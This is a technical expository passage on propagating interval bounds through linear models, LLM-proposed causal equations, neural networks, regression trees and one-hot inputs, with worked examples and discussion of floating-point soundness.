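The sign rule is also a quick way to check whether an equation makes sense. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) study whether language models can supply the numbers in a causal model in *Linear-LLM-SCM*. They start from a graph that shows which variables directly affect which. For each variable, they ask a language model for a linear equation in its direct causes. The prompt contains no data, but it gives the units and known range of every variable.

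A program then applies the sign rule to the proposed equation, using the known ranges of the causes as the box. If the resulting range lies within the known range of the target variable, the program accepts the equation. If not, it prompts the language model again and includes the limit that the equation broke.

In one logged case from an earthquake model, the target was lnamax, with an upper limit of 0.836, and its causes were lnR and Mw. The first proposal, $0.18-0.0012\,\text{lnR}+0.12\,\text{Mw}$, could reach 1.27. The next two could reach 1.01 and 0.86. The fourth, $0.12-0.0004\,\text{lnR}+0.07\,\text{Mw}$, had the range $[0.43,0.76]$ and passed. Nearly all of the change came from lowering the weight on Mw, whose upper limit, inferred from these figures, is about 9.1.

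An equation can pass this test and still be badly wrong. Yamaoka and colleagues print a response that proposes, for yearly income in units of $10,000,

$$\text{Income}=-10+1.5\,\text{Age}+8\,\text{Owner},$$

where Owner is 1 for homeowners and 0 for renters. With ages from 18 to 100, the sign rule gives $[17,148]$, well inside the permitted $[0,500]$. But the lower end means that an 18-year-old renter earns $170,000 a year. The test can also reject a good equation, if the worst case combines values of the causes that never occur together.

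Comparison with published coefficients is a harder test. Yamaoka and colleagues ran four language models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, on seven published causal graphs. No model was consistently the best, and the three larger ones gave varying answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The researchers advise against using such estimates in real clinical decisions.

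The range check also leaves out the random noise term in each equation, because it is not yet clear how well language models can estimate it. An accepted equation's prediction is therefore within the limits only before noise is added. If every allowed attempt fails, the program keeps the last proposal even though it breaks a limit.

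## Passing a box through a neural network or a regression tree

The sign rule also works inside a neural network, one layer at a time. Each neuron computes a linear function of the previous layer's values and then applies its activation, a fixed function such as ReLU. If the values in one layer lie in a known box, the sign rule gives an interval for the linear part of each neuron in the next layer, and applying the activation to both ends gives an interval for the neuron's output. These intervals form the next layer's box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) repeats this step from the input to the output. The usual reference is the 2018 paper by Gowal and colleagues, which builds on earlier uses of the idea.

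### One pass through a small network

Suppose that the layer before has centre $m$ and radius $r$, with one entry per neuron, and that the current layer has weights $W$, constants $b$ and an increasing activation $\sigma$. IBP computes

$$m'=Wm+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,\qquad \text{new box}=[\sigma(m'-r'),\ \sigma(m'+r')].$$

The first two formulas are the sign rule in centre-and-radius form. The third uses endpoints again because applying an increasing function to each endpoint gives the new bounds.

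Take a network with two inputs $p$ and $q$, each in $[0,1]$, two hidden neurons

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q),$$

and the output $h_2-h_1$. The pass goes as follows:

| Quantity | IBP interval | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| $p-q$ | $[-1,1]$ | $[-1,1]$ |
| $p+q$ | $[0,2]$ | $[0,2]$ |
| $h_1$ | $[0,1]$ | $[0,1]$ |
| $h_2$ | $[0,2]$ | $[0,2]$ |
| $h_2-h_1$ | $[-1,2]$ | $[0,2]$ |

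We can find the exact range by considering two cases. Since $p+q$ is never negative, $h_2=p+q$ in both. If $p\ge q$, then $h_1=p-q$ and the output is $2q$. If $p<q$, then $h_1=0$ and the output is $p+q$. Neither expression can be negative, and the output is 2 when both inputs are 1.

IBP gets its lower end of −1 by pairing $h_1=1$ with $h_2=0$. The network cannot produce this pair, because $h_1$ reaches 1 only at $p=1$, $q=0$, where $h_2$ is also 1. The pairs $(h_1,h_2)$ that it can produce fill a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, which has half the area of the box. The upper end of 2 is exact because its pair, $(0,2)$, is in the triangle. Methods that store how $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the inputs can rule out the −1, but a box stores only the range of each value.

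### Why the bound is sound

The proof is by induction over layers. The claim is that, for every input $x$ in the input box, the network's values in layer $k$ lie in the box that IBP computes for that layer.

The claim holds for the input layer by assumption. Suppose it holds for layer $k-1$, and take any $x$ in the input box. The values in layer $k-1$ then lie in that layer's box. The sign rule gives the smallest value $l$ and the largest value $u$ of each neuron's linear part over that box, so the linear part's value $a$ for input $x$ satisfies $l\le a\le u$. An increasing activation preserves order, so $\sigma(l)\le\sigma(a)\le\sigma(u)$. This is true for every neuron in layer $k$, so the claim holds for that layer. Applying the claim to the last layer gives the output bound.

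IBP is sound as long as each box contains every reachable point, even if the box also contains impossible combinations such as $(1,0)$ in the example. Each step computes the smallest box that contains the image of the previous box, so the intervals in the first hidden layer are exact. From the second linear step on, the previous box may contain points that no input produces, which can make the bound loose.

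A box can also be passed through a network whose layers do not form a simple chain, such as one in which a layer feeds several later ones. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) represents a network as a graph of operations in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. If the interval rule for each operation is sound, an induction over the operations in the order they are computed shows that the whole pass is sound.

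### Cost, and merging the last layer

IBP needs two matrix multiplications per linear layer, $Wm$ and $|W|r$, while an ordinary evaluation of the network (a forward pass) needs one. Gowal and colleagues therefore estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

IBP is fast, but its bounds are loose. On thirty benchmark problems about networks that recognise handwritten digits, IBP in the TorchLean system proved none. CROWN, a linear relaxation that bounds neurons by linear functions of earlier quantities, proved six but took nearly four times as long. IBP does better on networks trained with it. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, for instance, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) penalise the IBP bound on the worst-case loss during training.

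Gowal and colleagues remove part of this looseness for classifiers by merging the last layer with the score difference. Suppose the two hidden neurons above feed the scores of two classes, $s_A=h_1+h_2$ and $s_B=2h_1$. Plain IBP gives $[0,3]$ for $s_A$ and $[0,2]$ for $s_B$, and subtracting these intervals gives $[-2,3]$. If we subtract the formulas first, the difference is $h_2-h_1$, and the same hidden box gives $[-1,2]$.

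The last layer computes scores $Wz+b$ from the last hidden values $z$, and the property to check is that a given combination of these scores, $c^\top(Wz+b)+d$, is at most zero. Multiplying out gives a linear function of $z$ with weights $W^\top c$ and constant $c^\top b+d$, so the sign rule applies to it directly. Merging the property into the last layer in this way produces one row for each competing class, about as many rows as the original layer had, so it adds almost no work.

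Merging does not tighten the hidden box. If class A had an extra 0.5 in its score, it would win by at least 0.5 on every input, but the merged lower bound would be −0.5, which is too low to prove that A always wins.

### Activations that are not increasing

The endpoint rule fails for an activation that changes direction. GELU, a common choice in language models, falls from about −0.045 at −2 to its minimum of about −0.17 near −0.75, then rises to 0 at 0. On the interval $[-2,0]$, the endpoint rule gives $[-0.045,0]$, which misses most of GELU's values there. This error is worse than a loose bound because it breaks the induction, so the final range may exclude real outputs.

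Evaluating the function at its turning point as well, whenever the interval contains it, fixes this and here gives $[-0.17,0]$. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that an exact interval rule stays efficient for any activation made of finitely many rising and falling pieces. For a purely decreasing function, swapping the two endpoint values is enough.

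Softmax needs more care because each of its outputs depends on every score. It turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. For two scores, each in $[0,1]$, interval arithmetic gives $[1,2.72]$ for each exponential, $[2,5.44]$ for the total and $[0.18,1.36]$ for the quotient, although no softmax output can exceed 1. The last interval is too wide because interval arithmetic lets the same exponential take different values in the numerator and the total.

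A better rule uses the fact that each softmax output rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. The output is therefore smallest when its own score is at its lowest and all the others are at their highest, and largest in the opposite case. This gives the exact range, $[0.27,0.73]$. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) applies the rule to the logarithm of softmax, which appears in the usual training loss for classifiers, and proves that the bounds are tight.

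### Products of two uncertain quantities

The sign rule assumes that one factor of every product is a fixed weight. That is not so in attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different words. In the notation of George and colleagues, with queries $Q$, keys $K$, values $V$, a mask $M$ that hides some positions, and vectors of length $d$, it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+M\right)V.$$

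$Q$, $K$ and $V$ all depend on the input, so when the input is a box, both factors of $QK^\top$ are uncertain, as are both factors in the final product with $V$. IBP can still soundly bound each product from its four endpoint products.

Interval bounds on attention can be loose for two reasons. First, the endpoint rule ignores any dependence between a query and a key. If both equal $x$, with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, their product $x^2$ lies in $[0,1]$, but the rule gives $[-1,1]$. Second, softmax weights sum to 1, so their product with $V$ is a weighted average of the values, but a box around the weights does not enforce that sum. If two weights each lie in $[0.27,0.73]$ and both values are exactly 1, the average is always 1, but the interval sum is $[0.54,1.46]$.

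The weights of the network itself can be uncertain too. If the weight on $p$ in the neuron $h_1$ is only known to lie in $[0.9,1.1]$, the interval for $h_1$ grows to $[0,1.1]$ and the output bound to $[-1.1,2]$. For whole layers, Lorenz and colleagues use a rule by Rump. If $A$ and $B$ are interval matrices with centres $m_A,m_B$ and radii $r_A,r_B$, their product has

$$m_C=m_A m_B,\qquad r_C=(|m_A|+r_A)\,r_B+r_A\,|m_B|.$$

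Rump's rule takes three ordinary matrix multiplications, which computers do very fast. The endpoint rule is slower because it compares four endpoint products for each pair of entries, which is not an ordinary matrix multiplication. However, Rump's rule can give looser bounds. For $[1,3]\cdot[1,3]$, the endpoint rule gives $[1,9]$, and Rump's rule gives $4\pm5$, or $[-1,9]$.

In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) work out the excess for sequence models that multiply a stored state by an uncertain factor at every step. When the factor cannot be negative, the radius is too large by $r_A\min(r_B,|m_B|)$, which is 1 in the example. If both factors were $2\pm0.01$, the excess would be 0.0001, compared with a radius of about 0.04, so it hardly matters in a single product of narrow intervals.

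### Where interval weights come from

Interval weights arise when the training data are uncertain. An attacker who can alter training examples can change the trained model, and Lorenz and colleagues bound how much. They put a box around every training input and pass it through the network, which gives an interval for the loss. A backward pass then gives an interval for the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each weight. As in ordinary training, they subtract a multiple of the gradient from the current weights, which gives interval weights for the next step. The final weight box contains every model the attacker could have produced. If all of these models classify a test input correctly, no permitted change to the training data could have altered the prediction.

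The looseness can build up over the many steps of training. Suppose a single weight $w$ has loss $w^2/2$, so its gradient is $w$, and the step size is 0.1. Each update then computes $w-0.1w$. If the weight starts anywhere in $[-1,1]$, real training multiplies it by 0.9 at each step and brings it within about 0.005 of zero after fifty steps. Interval subtraction instead adds the radii of $w$ and $0.1w$, which multiplies the width by 1.1 at each step and gives an interval of roughly $[-117,117]$ after fifty steps. This bound is still sound, but it keeps growing even though every actual training run converges.

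In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use weight bounds of this kind for a different purpose, to prove a limit on the expected gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. This gap should be small if replacing one training example can change the trained model's losses only slightly. The weight bounds come from Abstract Gradient Training, a method by Sosnin and co-workers that tracks the reachable weights through training, mostly with IBP or CROWN.

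Intervals can also be passed backwards through a trained network. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is often used to explain which features influenced a prediction. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) bound this gradient for a box of inputs or a box of weights, to prove that small changes to either cannot alter the explanation much. Computing the forward and backward bounds together takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

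### Regression trees

A regression tree predicts a number by asking a series of yes/no questions about the input, such as "is the distance over five kilometres?". Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Talvitie and colleagues bound a tree on a box by recursion, starting at the top:

1. At a leaf, return the leaf's smallest and largest prediction on the box.
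2. At a question that has the same answer for the whole box, go to that branch only.
3. At any other question, bound both branches and return the lower of the two minima and the higher of the two maxima.

The recursion visits each node at most once. It is sound because it follows every path that an input in the box can take.

The version that Talvitie and colleagues describe passes the original box to both branches, even though an input can only enter the "yes" branch if the answer is yes. This can make the bounds loose. The earlier courier model with a fast road can be written as a tree with one question, whether the trip is over five kilometres. The "no" leaf predicts four minutes per kilometre, and the "yes" leaf predicts three minutes less than that. For trips of four to six kilometres, the leaves return $[16,24]$ and $[13,21]$, which combine to $[13,24]$, the same loose range that the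 sign rule gave. If the recursion narrows the box at the question, the "no" leaf receives trips of four to five kilometres and the "yes" leaf receives longer ones. The combined range is $[16,21]$, which is exact.

Without narrowing, the recursion can also visit leaves that no input in the box reaches. Let $p$ lie in $[0,1]$ and $q$ in $[0.7,1]$, and take this tree:

- If $p\le q$, predict 2.
- If $p>q$ and $p>0.5$, predict 5.
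- If $p>q$ and $p\le0.5$, predict 9.

Inputs in the box can give either answer to each question, so the recursion visits all three leaves and returns $[2,9]$. But no input in the box can reach the last leaf, which requires $q<p\le0.5$, because $q$ is at least 0.7. Narrowing the box after the first question excludes that leaf. An input with $p>q$ must have $p>0.7$, which settles the second question, so the range becomes $[2,5]$.

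A tree does not need narrowing if every leaf holds a constant and every question compares one input with a threshold, as in the trees that Talvitie and colleagues trained. The path to a leaf then requires each input to be above some thresholds and below others. If these conditions do not contradict each other and the input's interval overlaps each one separately, some value in the interval satisfies them all. Every leaf that the recursion visits is therefore reachable, and the result is the exact range. The exception is a path that contradicts itself, such as "over five kilometres" followed by "not over four", which can appear when someone edits or merges trees by hand.

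When a question involves several inputs, narrowing the box helps but may not remove every point that fails the condition. In the example, the narrowed box for $p>q$ still contains the point $p=0.8$, $q=0.9$, where $p<q$, so a later question could lead to another unreachable leaf.

### When rounding breaks the guarantee

All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic. Most neural networks run in float32, a number format with 24 significant binary digits. Above $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million), it can't represent odd numbers, so $2^{24}+1$ becomes $2^{24}$. An IBP program that uses this format also rounds the endpoints it computes. To stay sound, it must round outward, with lower endpoints rounded down and upper endpoints rounded up.

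*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a verifier built this way. It encloses the result of each operation between neighbouring representable numbers and treats an overflow as a failed proof. It can reject a candidate using ordinary arithmetic, but accepts one only using outward-rounded arithmetic. Xie and Alanwar similarly compute their certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, then re-check them using outward rounding, with some listed exceptions.

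Outward rounding makes the bound correct for a network computed in real numbers. The bound may still be wrong for the network that actually runs, because its computations are rounded too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, trace the problem to the order of additions. A small version of one of their examples is the sum of $1$, $1$, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$ in float32. Added in that order, the numbers give 2, which is the true value, and outward-rounded interval arithmetic returns $[2,2]$. But a machine that starts with $2^{24}$ and then adds the 1s loses each of them to rounding. Its final result is 0, which is outside the interval.

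If the order of addition is known and always the same, the interval program can follow it. When the sum starts from $2^{24}$, outward rounding gives $[0,4]$, which contains both the true sum and the computed one. Szász and colleagues prove that IBP done this way covers the deployed network's output if it also uses the network's number format. They also prove that no such guarantee exists when the order is unknown or varies between runs, as it often does on parallel hardware. Sorting the numbers by size does not always give the worst order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

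A verifier often cannot look up the order of operations. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), common file formats for exchanging networks omit the necessary details, so some researchers verify the network's program code instead. Hwang and colleagues define interval arithmetic for a fixed order of operations and round the endpoints to the nearest number, exactly as the network does. Their intervals are sound for the network as it runs, whereas outward rounding is usually used to bound the results of exact arithmetic.

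A machine-checked proof has the same limit. George and colleagues wrote a bit-by-bit model of float32 in Lean and proved that interval operations built on it enclose the true results. But the digit benchmarks ran on the computer's fast built-in arithmetic, which is opaque to Lean's logic, so they list as an assumption that this arithmetic matches the model.

How much this matters depends on the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a different kind of certificate, based on a bound on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. The certifier computed exactly, but the networks ran in float32. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for input changes between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found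 none at the usual sizes. For most certificates, the slack was larger than the rounding errors. Loose interval bounds probably get some protection in the same way, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

Someone who controls the weights can remove that protection. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In real arithmetic the certificates were unchanged, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers magnified the rounding errors about a million times, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had a false certificate at the usual size of input change.

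To avoid false certificates caused by rounding, Murray bounds the gap between the exact and rounded outputs over the whole input set and requires that much extra margin before issuing a certificate. The certifier rejects all the false certificates that the searches found and takes milliseconds per input. It loses few correct certificates except on the CIFAR-10 model, which classifies small colour photographs. Measuring that model's rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovers most of the lost certificates.

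## One-hot inputs to a linear model

A linear model that takes a category as input has one weight for each possible value. Suppose the courier firm adds the destination type to its model, with weights of 3 minutes for a tower block, 2.5 for an office, 1 for a house and −2 for a parcel locker. If the destination type is unknown, the smallest box containing the four one-hot codes is $[0,1]^4$. On this box, the sign rule gives a contribution between −2 and 6.5 minutes, although no destination type adds more than 3.

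The 6.5 comes from the input $(1,1,1,0)$, a destination that is a tower block, an office and a house at once. The box also contains $(0,0,0,0)$, which is no type of destination. With $k$ categories, the box has $2^k$ corners, but only $k$ of them are valid codes, which is 4 of 16 here and 10 of 1,024 for ten categories. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for explaining a model's decisions that divides the input space into a grid of boxes. The method skips boxes in which several indicators are 1, or none are, and this reduces the factor by which a variable with $k$ categories can enlarge the grid from $2^k$ to $k$.

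The sign rule is exact on a box, as *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) also notes for linear classifiers, so the looseness comes entirely from the choice of input set. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) describes the same problem in fairness checks. For a colour that is either white or black, the box around the two one-hot codes contains $(0,0)$, which represents no individual. Their method keeps the box but also requires the colour's inputs to form a valid one-hot code.

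### The one-hot rule

Let a one-hot group have indicators $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$, and let $R$ be the set of reachable categories, those that the input set still allows. The group contributes $\sum_i w_i x_i$ to the output. Exactly one indicator is 1, so this sum is simply the weight of the category that occurs. The contribution therefore satisfies

$$\min_{i\in R} w_i\ \le\ \sum_i w_i x_i\ \le\ \max_{i\in R} w_i,$$

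and both ends are exact, because each reachable category occurs in at least one permitted input.

If the input set is given as a box, a program can compute $R$ from the intervals. Category $i$ is reachable if the interval for $x_i$ contains 1 and the interval for every other indicator in the group contains 0. If no category passes this test, the box contains no valid code, so there is no output to bound.

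For the four destinations, the one-hot rule gives $[-2,3]$, while the sign rule gives $[-2,6.5]$. The sign rule's lower end is correct only because the input that attains it, $(0,0,0,1)$, happens to be the code for a locker. In a district without lockers, the last indicator is always 0 and the remaining weights are 3, 2.5 and 1. The sign rule then gives $[0,6.5]$, where the 0 comes from the all-zero input, which doesn't encode any destination. The one-hot rule gives $[1,3]$, which is tighter at both ends.

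Talvitie and colleagues suggest the rule to tighten their bounds for linear models. They state it for the upper bound, using the largest weight in the whole group. Leaving out unreachable categories can tighten the bound further.

### Adding up several groups

A model may have several categorical inputs next to its numerical ones. If $g$ runs over the groups, with reachable sets $R_g$, and $j$ runs over the numerical inputs, with $x_j$ in $[l_j,u_j]$, the largest output is

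$$\theta_0+\sum_g \max_{i\in R_g} w_{g,i}+\sum_j \max(\theta_j l_j,\ \theta_j u_j),$$

and the smallest output has the same form with minima. This follows from the earlier proof for sums of one-variable terms, once a whole group counts as a single variable with $k$ possible values. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, write their models in this form from the start. Each categorical feature selects one number from its own list, and the worst case is the intercept plus the smallest number on each list.

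In the courier model, a distance of 2 to 3 kilometres and 1 to 4 free couriers gave a range of $[14,22.5]$. Suppose the destination and the weather are also unknown, and the weather weights are 0 for dry, 3 for rain and 10 for snow. The destination contributes $[-2,3]$ and the weather contributes $[0,10]$, so the prediction lies in $[12,35.5]$. A box around all seven indicators gives the wider range $[12,42]$.

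Choosing the best entry in each group separately can save a lot of work. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) mentions models that predict how readily a protein binds to a stretch of DNA, where each position in the sequence is a one-hot group of four letters. To find the 20-letter sequence that a linear model scores highest, we can pick the letter with the largest weight at each position. This requires reading 80 weights instead of scoring more than a trillion sequences.

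The rule is exact if the groups vary freely, meaning that any combination of their reachable categories can occur. Otherwise, the bound may be loose. Suppose the firm delivers only to lockers in snow. The rule still pairs snow with a tower block and adds 13 minutes, but the worst permitted pair is snow with a locker, which adds 8. Merging the two groups into one, with a category for each permitted pair, makes the rule exact again. The merged group has nine categories (four destinations in dry weather, four in rain and one in snow). Merging soon becomes impractical, since five groups of ten categories can have up to 100,000 combinations.

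### The box bound depends on how the model is written

Subtracting any constant $c$ from every weight in a one-hot group and adding it to the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. Exactly one weight from the group counts towards each prediction, so the two changes cancel. Statisticians do this whenever they choose a reference category, whose weight then becomes zero. If the courier firm chooses a house as the reference category, the intercept rises by 1 and the weights become 2, 1.5, 0 and −3.

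The one-hot rule gives the same range before and after, but the box bound moves:

| $c$ | Weights after the shift | Box bound, including $c$ | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5, 4.5, 3, 0 | $[-2,\ 10.5]$ | 12.5 |
| 0 | 3, 2.5, 1, −2 | $[-2,\ 6.5]$ | 8.5 |
| 1 | 2, 1.5, 0, −3 | $[-2,\ 4.5]$ | 6.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5, 0, −1.5, −4.5 | $[-3.5,\ 3]$ | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0, −0.5, −2, −5 | $[-4.5,\ 3]$ | 7.5 |

When all $k$ categories are reachable and $k$ is at least 2, the width of the box bound is $\sum_i|w_i-c|$. Raising $c$ slightly moves it away from every weight below it and towards every weight above it, so the sum is smallest when as many weights lie below $c$ as above, which makes $c$ a median. For the destinations, any value from 1 to 2.5 is a median and gives a width of 6.5.

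Even this width is never less than the exact width, $w_{\max}-w_{\min}$ (5 in the example), because the largest and smallest weights alone contribute $|w_{\max}-c|+|w_{\min}-c|$, which is at least that much. The two widths agree only when every weight in between equals $c$. That is always possible with three categories, where $c$ can be the middle weight, but with four or more it requires the weights in between to be equal to each other.

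The upper end of the interval is exact when $c$ lies between the two largest weights, and the lower end is exact when $c$ lies between the two smallest. Someone whose software accepts only boxes can therefore get the exact interval $[-2,3]$ by running it on two versions of the model, one with each choice of $c$, and taking the upper end from the first and the lower end from the second.

If training penalises the sum of the absolute weights but not the intercept, it favours the shift $c$ that minimises $\sum_i|w_i-c|$, which also gives the narrowest box bound. Without a penalty, the training loss is the same for every shift.

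Adding a constant to the weights of a linear model can make its interval bounds much worse, even when the predictions stay the same. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the overall frequency of a class by the probability of each observed feature within that class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives a linear model with one group of inputs per feature. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example in which the classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether the listener likes each of four stations. They add 4 to every logarithm to make the numbers positive. Each listener gives one answer per station, so this adds 20 to every score (4 for the class and 4 for each station) and changes no prediction.

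For the class "young", the exact range of the original score is about $[-13.8,-2.6]$, and a box around the eight indicators gives the slightly wider $[-14.2,-2.3]$. With the added constant, the box bound becomes $[-18.3,1.8]$ after subtracting the 20 again. The score is the logarithm of a probability, so the new upper end corresponds to a probability of about 6. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this by always selecting exactly one number per feature.

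### Inputs that settle a classification

They use the worst case to explain individual predictions. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4, the score for "young" exceeds the score for "old" by about 2.5, so the classifier predicts "young". They define an explanation as a set of answers that guarantees this prediction whatever the other answers are.

With all four answers unknown, the smallest possible difference is −12.26. Fixing an answer at its actual value raises this worst case by the gap between that answer's weight and the smallest weight in its group. The gaps are about 6.42, 5.89, 0 and 2.48. The third is zero because liking station 3 already counts against "young". Taking the largest gaps first, the answers on stations 1 and 2 together raise the worst case by 12.31, to about 0.05, just above zero. Each fixed answer adds one to the size of the set, so if the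 largest gaps fall short, no other set of the same size or smaller can work. Most of the computation is sorting the gaps.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) extends the method to models that decline to decide when the score falls between two thresholds. To explain why a model declined, the fixed inputs must keep the largest possible score below the upper threshold and the smallest above the lower one. Fixing an input may help a lot with one bound and little with the other, so sorting no longer works. The paper uses an integer program instead. Solving it is NP-hard, but on ten public datasets it was faster than an earlier method that did not guarantee the smallest explanation.

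Their definition lets every feature vary over its own interval. That suits numerical inputs, but explanations could become longer than necessary if someone applied it to each one-hot indicator separately. Suppose a score is −4 plus the destination's weight, and lies between −6 and −1 for every destination. The score is then negative whatever the destination. But the box formed by the separate intervals allows scores up to 2.5, because it includes inputs with several destinations at once. For a delivery to a house, the shortest explanation would then have to include a fact such as "not a tower block", which doesn't affect the decision.

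### Probabilities in place of a known category

Sometimes the input is a probability for each category, such as a weather forecast. These vectors form the simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. For these inputs, a linear model returns a weighted average $\sum_i w_i p_i$ of the category weights, which lies between the smallest and largest weights. The range over the simplex is therefore the same as over the one-hot codes. Anderson and colleagues also use this fact in their derivations.

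A box is itself a product of simplices with two entries each. A numerical input $x$ in $[l,u]$ can be written as $x=la+ub$, where $a$ and $b$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The term $\theta x$ then becomes $(\theta l)a+(\theta u)b$, and its maximum is the larger of the two weights $\theta l$ and $\theta u$, which is the sign rule.

A forecast usually narrows the probabilities down further. Let each $p_i$ lie in an interval $[l_i,u_i]$, where the lower limits sum to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. To find the largest output:

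1. Give every category its lower limit.
2. Raise the category with the largest weight until it reaches its upper limit or the total reaches 1.
3. Continue with the next largest weight until the total is 1.

For the smallest output, start with the smallest weight instead.

An exchange argument shows that this procedure is optimal. Suppose some vector leaves category $i$ below its upper limit while category $j$, with a smaller weight, is above its lower limit. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of probability from $j$ to $i$ raises the output by $\varepsilon(w_i-w_j)$, so that vector was not the best. The procedure stops at a vector where no such move is possible. Anderson and colleagues solve the same allocation problem, with lower limits of zero, as a step in describing a single neuron exactly. They note that computing a weighted median instead of sorting the weights makes the running time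 linear in the number of categories.

Take the weather weights from before:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (minutes) | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Permitted probability | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Vector with the largest output | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Vector with the smallest output | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The lower limits sum to 0.55, which leaves 0.45 to distribute. The output is largest when snow gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper limit, and rain gets the remaining 0.3. The contribution is then $0.5\cdot3+0.2\cdot10=3.5$ minutes. The output is smallest when dry weather gets 0.4 and rain gets 0.05, which makes the contribution $0.25\cdot3+0.05\cdot10=1.25$ minutes.

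The sign rule on the three intervals gives $[1.1,3.8]$, not much wider than the exact $[1.25,3.5]$. The bound is this tight only because the model's constant of 12 is separate from the weather weights. If the firm had added the constant to each weight, making them 12, 15 and 22, the sign rule would give $[7.7,21.8]$, while the exact range would be $[13.25,15.5]$.

The same procedure tightens the bounds on the last step of attention. In the earlier example, with two softmax weights in $[0.27,0.73]$ and two values of 1, it starts with both weights at 0.27, for a total of 0.54, then distributes the remaining 0.46 and returns exactly 1 instead of $[0.54,1.46]$. If the values are also intervals, we can use their upper ends for the maximum and their lower ends for the minimum, because softmax weights are never negative.

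### Tile coding

One-hot groups can also come from numerical inputs. The simplest way is to cut a variable's range into bins and use one indicator per bin. A linear model on these indicators is a step function. Its predictions are coarse because all inputs in a bin get the same value.

Tile coding refines this by using several such partitions, called tilings, each shifted slightly from the others. The cells of a tiling are called tiles. Two inputs that share a tile in one tiling may fall into different tiles in another, so the model can distinguish them, as *Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (2019) explains. *Two geometric input transformation methods for fast online reinforcement learning* (2018) credits Albus with introducing the technique in 1975. It became common in reinforcement learning, where an agent must estimate how good each state is.

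The tiles of one tiling cover the whole input space without overlapping, so every input lies in exactly one of them. Each tiling is therefore a one-hot group, and the output is the sum of one weight per tiling. *Some Simulation Results for Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning Algorithms* (2016) describes a scheme with two tilings. The first has 36 rectangles, and the second has 42 because shifting it left some edges of the state space uncovered, which required extra rectangles. Exactly two of the 78 features are 1 at any state.

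In a small example, one variable $x$ is covered by two tilings with tiles of width 1, the second shifted by one half. Suppose $x$ lies in $[1.2,2.8]$. In the first tiling, $x$ can be in $[1,2)$, which has weight 5, or $[2,3)$, which has weight 7. In the second, it can be in $[0.5,1.5)$, $[1.5,2.5)$ or $[2.5,3.5)$, which have weights 4, 6 and 3.

If each of the five indicators can vary independently between 0 and 1, the output lies in $[0,25]$, with every tile off at the lower bound and all five on at the upper bound. The one-hot rule allows exactly one active tile per tiling, so adding the smallest weight from each tiling gives the lower bound and adding the largest gives the upper bound, for an interval of $[5+3,\ 7+6]=[8,13]$.

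The exact range is slightly narrower. As $x$ increases from 1.2 to 2.8, the output starts at 9 and changes to 11 at $x=1.5$, 13 at $x=2$ and 10 at $x=2.5$, so the range is $[9,13]$. The rule's lower bound of 8 would need $x$ to be below 2 for the first tiling and at least 2.5 for the second, which is impossible because all tilings encode the same input.

With one variable, we can get the exact range by going through the pieces between tile edges, as above, but the number of pieces grows quickly with more variables. Talvitie and colleagues apply the one-hot rule to an agent that swings up a simulated robot arm, whose state has four variables. Its finest 12 tilings cut these variables into 6, 7, 6 and 7 cells, giving 1,764 tiles each. If a box of states straddles one edge of every tiling along each variable, it touches 16 tiles in each tiling, and a box around the indicators could add up all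 16 weights, though only one of them can count. The one-hot rule uses 192 weights to bound the contribution of these 12 tilings, while an exact search would have to go through $13^4=28{,}561$ pieces if all the edges are at different positions.

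## One-hot inputs to neural networks, decision trees and kernel classifiers

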